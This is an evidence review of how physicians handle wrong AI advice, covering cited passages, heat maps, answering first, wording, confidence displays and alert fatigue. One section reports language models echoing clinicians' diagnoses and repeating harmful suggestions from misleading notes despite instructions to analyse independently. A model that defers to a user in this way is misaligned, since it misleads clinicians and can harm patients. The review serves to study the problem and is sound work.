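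One remedy for rare errors is to have reviewers encounter errors more often. Ong and colleagues propose simulation exercises in which the AI fails, along with unannounced breaks from AI, both modelled on pilot training. A hospital could go further and mix planted errors into everyday work, with software that reveals each one before it can reach a patient. In the example with two-minute checks, the reviewer doesn't check the assistant that is wrong 2% of the time. If planted errors raised the apparent rate to 5%, and missing one mattered to the reviewer as much as missing a real one, checking would again be worth the time. The reviewer would then catch 16 of the 20 real errors in every 1,000 answers and spend 2,000 minutes checking, or about two hours for each real error caught.

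## Do explanations, heat maps and citations help experts spot errors?

If an AI gives only its conclusion, a physician has to work through the whole case to check it. If it also shows its reasons, the physician may be able to see that they are bad. Developers have tried to show these reasons with heat maps, citations to guidelines or textbooks, and full written explanations from language models. According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, heat maps should help clinicians notice when software has relied on an irrelevant part of an image, although researchers have found that they can also mislead.

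Much of the research on explanations has measured outcomes other than error detection, such as trust. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical software, most of them with fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally made clinicians trust the software more and feel surer of their diagnoses, but often took more mental effort. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists were more willing to adopt an AI for staging lung cancer if it came with any of three kinds of explanation. But greater trust is a benefit only when the advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* measured accuracy, but all of the advice it tested was correct. To learn whether explanations help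 people catch errors, researchers have to analyze the cases with wrong advice separately.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues tested citations in a dermatology study. They built a system called CORA, which searches guidelines and a textbook, gives the most relevant passages to a language model, and displays the model's answer with the passages it cites. Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. Before keeping or changing each answer, they rated whether the cited passages supported CORA's answer.

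Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. We can also work out from the published counts what happened when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right alone | Physician right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

In 44 of the cases where CORA was wrong, the physician's first answer was also wrong. None of those cases ended with a right answer, so no gains offset the loss. Second thoughts alone probably explain little of the loss, because when physicians began with the right answer and CORA agreed, they switched to a wrong one in only 6 of 473 cases.

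How physicians responded to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought the citations supported it.

| Physician's view of the citations | Physician first wrong, CORA right: changed to the right answer | Physician first right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

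Physicians kept a right answer in 23 of 25 cases when the citations looked poor, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one looked good. They were also much worse at telling right advice from wrong when a citation looked good. They changed their answers nearly as often when CORA was wrong as when it was right, and the small difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

It was usually sensible to follow an answer that seemed to have support. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases where a citation looked supportive and only one of the physician and CORA was right. A physician who learned from experience would therefore come to trust such answers and be poorly prepared for the exceptions.

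The groups behind the figures of 8 in 23 and 23 in 25 are small. The true share of right answers that physicians keep when a citation looks good could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The study also didn't randomly assign good and bad citations, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see the passage as supportive, while those who were sure of it may have looked for faults. Chanda's team told participants to judge the citations separately from the answer, and repeated this above every rating, but people may not be able to do that fully. Some of the difference might therefore have appeared even if the citations had been hidden.

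The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show whether citations made physicians better or worse at catching errors overall. The physicians probably read the cited passages more carefully than they would in a clinic, where a busy physician might notice only that the answer has a footnote. In the study, they had to rate every passage before they could continue, and software had highlighted the relevant sentences. The researchers also withheld the names of the guidelines and the textbook. In ordinary use, those names could make a passage seem more authoritative. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations, even randomly chosen ones, raised non-experts' trust in a language model's answers.

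### A biased model that showed its bias

An earlier experiment did compare advice with and without explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), tested clinicians who care for hospital patients in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Participants decided whether each of nine patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

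*Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, a news summary of the experiment, gives the results as changes from the clinicians' accuracy without AI. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference of only about two points that could be due to chance. The gap in clinicians' accuracy between the two models was 14.2 points without explanations and 13.5 with them, so explanations barely reduced how much clinicians depended on the model's quality.

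These explanations did reveal what was wrong with the model. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Weak bones are common at that age and help little in distinguishing the three diseases.

The clinicians may have missed the flaw because a highlighted area shows only a location. To see the flaw, a clinician has to recognise that the colour lies on bone, guess that the model is responding to the bone's density, and realise that this has little to do with the patient's breathing. One of these steps would be easy to miss, especially for someone who doesn't interpret X-rays for a living. The ribs also overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, so colour over them might seem to mark a reasonable place to find pneumonia.

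### Why do the mammography experiments disagree?

Pesapane's experiment in Milan found a much larger benefit. The radiologists read the same mammograms alone, then with the AI's recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heat maps, with at least a month between readings. AuntMinnieEurope reports that with heat maps, readers followed the altered advice about half as often. The rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8% for advice shown first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% for advice shown afterwards. The two least experienced readers followed altered advice shown first in 25 of 60 cases (41.7%) without heat maps and 12 of 60 (20.0%) with them.

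The researchers' adjusted estimate shows a smaller drop than the raw counts. Their odds ratio of 0.56 for advice shown first would bring a rate of 36.1% down to about 24%, rather than 17.8%. It also isn't clear whether heat maps made readers more discerning or just more reluctant to follow the AI. Where the researchers left the AI's advice unaltered, readers were right 86.2% of the time alone and 90.1% with the AI and heat maps, so they can't have rejected all of the good advice. But AuntMinnieEurope gives no figure for unaltered advice without heat maps, and readers may have used more of the good advice without them.

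*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) found no measurable benefit from heat maps. The 92 radiologists rated both breasts on 15 mammograms, and the AI's suggestion was deliberately wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. The researchers randomly assigned some of the radiologists to see the suggestions alone, with a heat map, or with both a heat map and a chart of the features that had supposedly influenced the AI. The three groups' errors did not differ significantly. Across the whole study, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

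One possible reason for the disagreement is the order of the readings in Milan. The heat maps always came in the third round. By then, each reader had seen every mammogram twice and received 60 altered recommendations. Some readers may have remembered cases or grown wary of the AI. Nobody read the mammograms a third time without heat maps, so we can't tell how much the readers would have improved without them.

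The heat maps may also have helped readers spot the errors. The Milan researchers altered the AI's recommendations, but AuntMinnieEurope doesn't mention any change to the heat maps. If the researchers didn't change them, the heat maps still showed the AI's original analysis. A reader could then have become suspicious on seeing a bright patch over a tumour beside a recommendation that was too reassuring. A real error would often lack this clue, since an AI that misses a tumour may not highlight it either.

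Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment gives some reason to doubt this explanation. A senior radiologist drew its heat maps by marking the areas most likely to be diseased, so the maps could have conflicted with the wrong suggestions too. The radiologists opened the maps in 83% of the cases where they were available but still made about as many errors as the group without them.

But that experiment could easily have missed a benefit. The researchers divided the radiologists among seven groups, with an average of only 13 people in each, and four of those groups tested videos about AI. The comparison also covered every breast, including the 22 with correct suggestions. Elsewhere in the paper, the average errors are close to zero because ratings that were too high cancelled out ratings that were too low. If the researchers compared the heat-map groups in the same way, they could have missed even a large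 drop in the number of wrong ratings.

The participants also differed. Pesapane's were breast radiologists, while more than half of Rezazade Mehrizi's read fewer than ten mammograms a week. Specialists may be better at judging whether a highlighted area deserves concern. But the Milan results don't fully fit this explanation, because the largest drop there was among the least experienced readers.

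Other experiments on heat maps are mostly discouraging. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in the same fixed order as the Milan readers. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and heat maps brought it to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance. That average doesn't show how the neurosurgeons did when the AI was wrong. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment on chest X-rays in which heat maps made radiologists defer more quickly to the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Dratsch's readers also had heat maps, yet misjudged most of the images that came with wrong suggestions.

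The Milan experiment is the best evidence that heat maps can help experts reject wrong advice, but it had only six readers and did not properly control for the order of the readings. Jabbour's experiment deserves more weight because it was randomised and far larger, although its participants were not specialists in reading images.

### When does an explanation expose an error?

An explanation can help a reviewer judge advice only if it tends to look worse when the advice is wrong. Let *a* be the chance that an explanation looks sound when the advice is right, and *b* the chance that it looks sound when the advice is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a sound-looking explanation changes the odds that the advice is right as follows:

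$$\text{odds after seeing the explanation} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

A convincing explanation is strong evidence for the advice if the assistant is much more likely to give one when the advice is right than when it is wrong. If it is equally likely to give one in both cases, the explanation is no evidence at all.

Chanda's study allows an estimate of both numbers for citations. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions, and the researchers counted an answer as supported if at least two of them thought that at least one citation supported it. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

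| Majority view of the citations | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 143 | 11 |
| None supports the answer | 25 | 13 |

Citations looked supportive for 85% of the right answers (143 of 168) and 46% of the wrong ones (11 of 24). The odds that CORA was right were 7 to 1 overall, 13 to 1 when the citations looked supportive, and about 2 to 1 when they didn't.

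This makes citations useful for deciding which answers to check first. A reviewer who closely examined only the 38 unsupported answers would encounter 13 of the 24 errors, while 38 answers picked at random would contain about five. But the reviewer would not examine the other 11 errors, which are the ones physicians find most persuasive. Rejecting every unsupported answer without examining it would also be a mistake, because two-thirds were right.

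Under the previous section's rule, a check is worthwhile when *qsL* is greater than *c*. An explanation can help by making a check quicker (a lower *c*) or more likely to find an error (a higher *s*). It can do harm by lowering the reviewer's estimate of *q*, the chance that the answer is wrong, too far. In Chanda's sample, a supportive citation justified lowering that estimate from 12.5% to about 7%. This is still above the 4.2% break-even point in the earlier example of two-minute checks, so the answer would still be worth checking. But a reviewer who takes the citation as proof will put the risk near zero and skip the check.

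Whether an explanation makes an error easier to find depends on the error. Suppose an AI recommends penicillin and gives as one of its reasons that the patient has no drug allergies. If the patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, a physician can find the mistake in seconds. Now suppose the AI mistakes one form of rosacea, a skin disease that reddens the face, for another, and cites a textbook passage that accurately describes the form it chose. A physician who checks the passage will find nothing wrong with it. To discover the error, they would have to compare the patient's skin with the descriptions of both forms, which is as much work as making the diagnosis without the AI.

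Chanda and colleagues think physicians had trouble with this second kind of citation. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact that would settle the question. The physicians often couldn't tell when that fact was missing, and a passage on the right topic made a wrong answer look verified.

Heat maps have a similar limitation. Pesapane writes that they show "where, not why", and can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing. If an AI mistakes a harmless lump for a cancer, the heat map will probably highlight the lump. The radiologist will agree that this is the right place to look, and may therefore find the wrong diagnosis more credible. A heat map is more likely to expose an error if the AI has responded to something obviously irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of the image.

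Written reasons may be even less informative if the AI produces them to fit an answer it has already chosen. A fluent model can often generate an argument for a wrong answer, so *a* and *b* may be nearly equal. This may be why, when the AI was wrong, lay people in Xu's experiment had the largest losses with written explanations, though that difference could have been chance.

An explanation can only help experts if they read it. In Rezazade Mehrizi's experiment, radiologists who had access to the chart of features looked at it for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. They used the heat maps far more, perhaps because a coloured image is easier to interpret than a row of bars.

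Explanations probably help least when the AI misses something, because they cover only what it mentions. When a mammography system leaves a cancer unmarked, the person reading the scan has no mark to question. The drafted reply that mistook a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug could have cited sound advice on stomach bugs for every sentence and still missed the diagnosis.

Chanda and colleagues suggest that a system could warn physicians when its search has found only weak evidence, show whether a source proves the answer or merely concerns the same subject, and require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. Showing whether a source proves the answer would address the problem most directly, but may be hard to do reliably. Software that could always recognise an irrelevant passage could also withhold many of the wrong answers before a physician saw them.

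They also propose an experiment to separate the effect of citations from that of the answers. Researchers would give physicians right and wrong answers, each with a passage that supports it, one that is only on the same topic, one that contradicts it, or no passage at all. If physicians gave up more right answers when a wrong one came with a passage on the same topic than when it came with no passage, that would be good evidence that the citation itself was harmful.

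## Does the order, wording or stated confidence of advice matter?

Hospitals can also change how their software presents advice to physicians without adding explanations. The software could hide the advice until the physician has recorded an answer, describe a risk instead of recommending an action, or show the system's confidence level.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Advice that physicians see before making their own diagnosis can anchor their judgement. A physician who writes down "heart failure" before the software wrongly suggests "pneumonia" has examined the case without that influence, and now has a disagreement to resolve.

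In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of order on lay people judging criminal cases. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three cases with seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence. They rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also rated each defendant, and its rating contradicted the witness statements in the third case. Half of the participants gave their own judgement and then confirmed or modified the AI's rating. The other half did these steps in reverse order.

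| Right answers in the case where the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with the AI's rating off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision to confirm or modify the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first did much better until they saw the AI's rating, then lost most of their advantage. The remaining gap of 9 points could easily be due to chance. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. With the AI's rating on the screen, 31.3% of those who judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

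Few people adopted the AI's wrong rating. In the first experiment, only 10 of the 74 who judged first did so, which makes the catch rate 86%. But another 32 settled on "medium", although the witnesses all pointed the same way. The AI's advice had led many of them to abandon a right answer.

The software may have undone some of the benefit of judging first. At the second step, people had to confirm the AI's rating or press a button to modify it, so the AI's rating became the starting point again instead of their own answer.

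The order of advice has made little clear difference to how professionals handle wrong advice. The radiologists in Pesapane's experiment followed altered recommendations about equally often whether they saw them before or after deciding. Physicians in Xu's experiment seemed to defer more when the advice came first, but that difference could be due to chance.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who answered first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. The gap when the AI was wrong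 is well within the range of chance. Taken at face value, the pattern suggests that answering first made people a little more resistant to both good and bad advice.

The eight participants who answered before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing it. They revised about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's, so they were mostly working without its help.

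Dermatologists who decided before seeing an AI's advice also rarely changed their answers. According to *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), they kept 487 of 569 right answers when the advice was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 86%. But when they were wrong and the advice was right, they corrected only 139 of 1,384 answers, a relative AI reliance of 10%. They gave up right answers at least as readily as they corrected wrong ones, so the high self-reliance reflects reluctance to change answers rather than skill at spotting wrong advice. Deciding first may not be the cause of this reluctance, because these figures include no dermatologists who saw the advice first.

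### What judging first can cost

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered with ordinary references, pasted their answers into the system, and could then revise them. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, then compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both.

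Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who saw it second averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 16 points.

This doesn't mean that seeing the AI's analysis first is safer, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it. When an adviser is that good, anything that makes physicians defer to it more will tend to raise their average score, even if they also follow more of its mistakes. The trial does show one sign of harm. Among physicians who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and rose in 52.

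Answering first also took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, although chance could explain that difference. When the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, which chance would not readily explain. The radiologists in Fogliato's study took no longer when they answered first, perhaps because they spent little time reconsidering.

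A less obvious drawback is that a language model may repeat the physician's diagnoses. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had received them and 3% where it hadn't. The AI had been instructed to disregard the physician's answer in its own analysis.

An AI's agreement is less informative when the AI tends to echo the user's answer. Suppose a physician is right 70% of the time, and an independent AI agrees with 80% of their right answers and 10% of their wrong ones. When the two agree, the physician is right about 95% of the time. If the AI instead echoes the physician, agreeing with 95% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, that figure drops to about 82%. A physician who believes this AI's agreement is an independent second opinion will be too confident.

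In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured the effect using simulated clinicians. They gave 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models in 21 configurations, some of which reasoned for longer before answering. Each model analysed a case without notes, with an expert's notes that included the right diagnosis, or with misleading notes that left it out and proposed plausible next steps that could harm the patient.

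The models listed the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's notes than when they worked alone, though some of this gain was probably copying. With the misleading notes, they listed it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o listed it almost 30 points less often. Over 20 runs, the average model repeated at least once 41% of the suggestions that clinicians had rated as potentially causing severe harm, and 32% of those rated as potentially fatal.

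Models that resist bad arguments may also resist good ones. When GPT-4o had the right diagnosis, a plausible argument for a wrong one changed its answer 97% of the time. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering changed their answers in only 6% to 7% of such cases. But when they were wrong, they accepted a correct argument only about 27% of the time. These models are no longer the newest, and they differ so much that it is hard to predict how a current one would behave.

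Some of the harm seems easy to reduce. Lopez and colleagues added a line to the notes saying the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. In the three models they tested, this recovered the right diagnoses lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes, but it didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. Lopez and colleagues also recommend asking the model for its own list of diagnoses before showing it the clinician's, at least with models that conform easily.

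Physicians can still commit to an answer first under that arrangement, because the software can withhold their answer from the model until the model has produced its own. The radiologists in Fogliato's study used an AI that analysed only the image, so their answers could not influence its output.

### Instructions and descriptions

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether wording changes the influence of biased advice. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call described a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers randomly varied his race and religion. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought he might become violent.

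Some participants worked without AI. Others saw advice from an unbiased model, or from one that recommended calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians' decisions to call the police. A value of 1 means no difference. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 40% of Black men.

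| Advice | Black compared with white men | Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | Effect of advice pointing to the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Biased description | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Unbiased description | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |

Both clinicians and non-experts treated the groups measurably differently only when they received biased instructions. The wordings differed most clearly in the last column, where a biased instruction nearly tripled the odds of a call to the police, while a biased description had no detectable effect. The evidence on racial disparity is weaker, because the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could be due to chance.

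A description may help because it leaves the clinician to decide what to do. Someone who reads that a call carries a risk of violence can look for signs of violence in the summary. But the two versions differed in more than wording, because when the model predicted no violence, the instruction recommended medical help while the description showed no flag.

Descriptions also reduced the effect of unbiased advice, from 2.74 to 1.57. Oddly, clinicians followed the unbiased flags and ignored the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended the police too often to seem reasonable. If so, the softer wording helped clinicians resist an obvious bias and might help less with a subtler one. The experiment measured disparities between groups of callers, so it doesn't show how often clinicians caught individual mistakes.

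### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence display, like an explanation, helps a reviewer find errors only if it tends to look worse when the advice is wrong. A system that is right 90% of the time could display "90% confident" beside every answer, which would be accurate on average but wouldn't help the reviewer tell which answers are wrong.

The table compares two invented systems that each give 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and mark some as "unsure".

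| | Right answers marked | Wrong answers marked | Errors among unmarked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident when wrong | 90 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 30 of 840 (3.6%) |
| Equally confident either way | 135 of 900 | 15 of 100 | 85 of 850 (10%) |

Checking every marked answer takes about the same amount of work with either system, but the reviewer encounters 70 errors with the first and 15 with the second. If the reviewer is also less careful with the other answers because they are unmarked, the second system could be worse than one with no marks.

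Few researchers have tested how clinicians respond to displays of an AI system's certainty. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two relevant studies among the 45 it included. In one, showing the system's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the system appeared highly certain. In the other, when the system was unsure, explanations helped experts but not non-experts.

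Clinicians may also pay more attention to a symbol than to the number beside it. In Fogliato's study, radiologists could see the AI's confidence in every finding, and a red triangle marked those at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw the output immediately reported 48% of the findings rated at 60% to 65%, but 20% of those rated at 55% to 59%. Among those who gave their own answer before seeing it, the figures were 40% and 25%. The AI's confidence was nearly the same in both ranges, so the developer's choice of cut-off could affect whether a radiologist reports a disease.

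A warning can come from a system other than the one that gave the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians saw ratings from three other language models. Outside ratings were a good fit because researchers had inserted errors into ChatGPT's advice, and ChatGPT's own confidence would have little to do with those errors. Physicians who saw the ratings did better, but they also saw ChatGPT's test accuracy, so the trial can't show which cue helped.

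### Making people stop and think

Answering first is one of several ways to make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared it with two others in an experiment with 199 lay people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, looking for the one with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

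Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The rest had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Results didn't differ measurably among the last three designs, so the table combines them.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Answer first, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
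| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people pause reduced the share who adopted the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%, but they still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that they also used good suggestions slightly less. By a rough calculation, they were right on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately.

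Some participants who saw the suggestion immediately also saw a message giving the AI's confidence whenever it was low. The experiment found no evidence that they did better than those who saw only the suggestion and explanation.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Busy physicians might therefore learn to click through a forced pause, or type a careless first answer just to see the AI's answer. Letting them choose whether to see the advice isn't enough either. Wrong advice still misled physicians in Qazi's first trial, even though they had that choice and 20 hours of AI training.

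### Which measures have the best evidence?

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they help experts handle wrong advice.

| Measure | Main evidence | Tested on wrong advice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe a risk instead of giving an instruction | Adam and colleagues: 438 clinicians | Yes, biased advice | Biased advice lost its measurable influence, and good advice lost some |
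| 2. Show ratings from other models | *Behavioral Nudges* trial: 72 physicians | Half of the cases had errors, but the published score is an average | 7.6 points higher |
| 3. Make people answer first, click or wait | Buçinca and colleagues: 199 lay people | Yes | 27% right, compared with 8% |
| 4. Have professionals answer first | Fogliato and colleagues: 19 veterinary radiologists | Yes | 66% right, compared with 62%; could be chance |
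| | Everett and colleagues: 70 physicians | No, average accuracy only | 82%, compared with 85% when the AI came first; could be chance |
| 5. Show the system's own confidence | Two studies in the review of 45 | The review gives only overall results | Mixed |

Wording ranks first because it was tested in a randomised experiment with hundreds of clinicians and systematically wrong advice, though this was a single experiment on an unusual decision. Ratings from other models could rank higher if researchers published separate scores for sound and flawed recommendations. Buçinca's result is clearer than the results for wording or ratings, but it comes from lay people choosing ingredients, and Agudo and colleagues found no lasting benefit when lay people made their own judgement first.

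Having physicians record an answer before they see the AI's advice may not keep them from switching to a wrong one, but it lets a hospital check later how often the advice led them to abandon a right answer.

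## Do experts also reject advice that is right?

A hospital that has no record of first answers may still have a log of overrides. A high override rate doesn't by itself show that physicians are vigilant, because a physician who rejects all advice unread has the highest rate possible. To learn anything about error detection from the override rate, the hospital also has to know how much of the rejected advice was wrong.

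### Drug-safety alerts

Prescribing software warns physicians when a drug might interact with another, trigger an allergy, or be unsafe for a patient with weak kidneys. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that physicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports an average override rate of about 80% for drug-interaction alerts.

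In many of these studies, pharmacists or physicians later reviewed patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The table shows the results of one study of outpatient clinics from Poly's review. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
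| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |

Physicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but the reviewers approved of nearly all the allergy overrides and hardly any of the kidney overrides. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) also found that physicians overrode 78% of kidney alerts. Its reviewers examined a sample of those overrides and considered 29% appropriate.

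These judgements depend heavily on who sets the criteria. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined drug-interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011, the same years as the study in the table, and found the same override rate of 60%. But its reviewers judged 68% of the overrides they sampled appropriate, compared with 12% in the table. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, so the gap probably comes from different criteria rather than careless reviewing. Across the studies that O'Sullivan's team collected, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3% to over 90%.

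An override can also be appropriate when the alert is right. Two drugs may interact, but a physician may still have good reason to prescribe both and watch the patient closely. "Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons physicians gave, though Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirmed they had monitored the patients.

Some of the rejected alerts probably warned of real risks. In one intensive-care study in Poly's review, reviewers found actual or potential harm from the drug after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The study was observational, and the inappropriate overrides may have involved patients who were already sicker.

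### How false alarms wear down attention

The medical students in Lyell's prescribing experiment followed most of the false alerts, whereas practising physicians reject most false alerts. But the students had just read that the software was "highly accurate". Practising physicians have seen thousands of alerts, many of them unhelpful, such as allergy warnings for drugs the patient has already taken safely. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a way to find such alerts by searching the patient's record for earlier doses.

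The loss of attention that follows is usually called alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for it. One is overload, where clinicians receive more alerts than they can sort through. The other is desensitisation, where they gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. The study used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Each typically received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts and about a fifth of the reminders.

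The results support overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time.

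But a lower acceptance rate isn't always a sign of fatigue. A physician who gets six reminders in a short visit may sensibly act on only the two that matter most. The study counted accepted alerts but didn't assess which ones should have been accepted, so it can't distinguish sensible choices from inattention. Acceptance of drug alerts was also so close to zero that it could not have fallen much.

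Ignoring most alerts can be a mistake even if most are useless. Suppose one drug alert in 100 should change the prescription, and reading an alert takes ten seconds. The physician then spends about 17 minutes reading for each alert that matters, which is well worth it to avoid a dangerous prescription. But the physician notices every interruption and seldom learns when an alert has prevented harm.

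### Good suggestions that physicians leave out

Physicians might use advice better if it were more often worth reading. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2026) tested this with a benchmark of 100 cases based on written questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 to 9. A good plan should include the actions rated 7 or higher and avoid those rated 3 or lower.

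The score for a plan combines precision (*P*), the share of its listed actions that are appropriate, with recall (*R*), the share of the appropriate actions that it includes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Actions that could prevent or cause severe harm count much more in both precision and recall. A cautious plan with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 64%, because it leaves out half of what the patient needs, even though nearly everything in it is right. Adding suggestions that raise recall to 70% but lower precision to 85% raises the score to 77%.

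In April 2026, 101 US physicians in general fields each wrote plans for six of these cases. For two cases they could use ordinary references but no AI, for two they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. They scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone.

The chat transcripts may help explain the shortfall. In 222 conversations, physicians sent an average of 1.8 messages and then left out many of the appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4's, so the physicians must have contributed something the model lacked.

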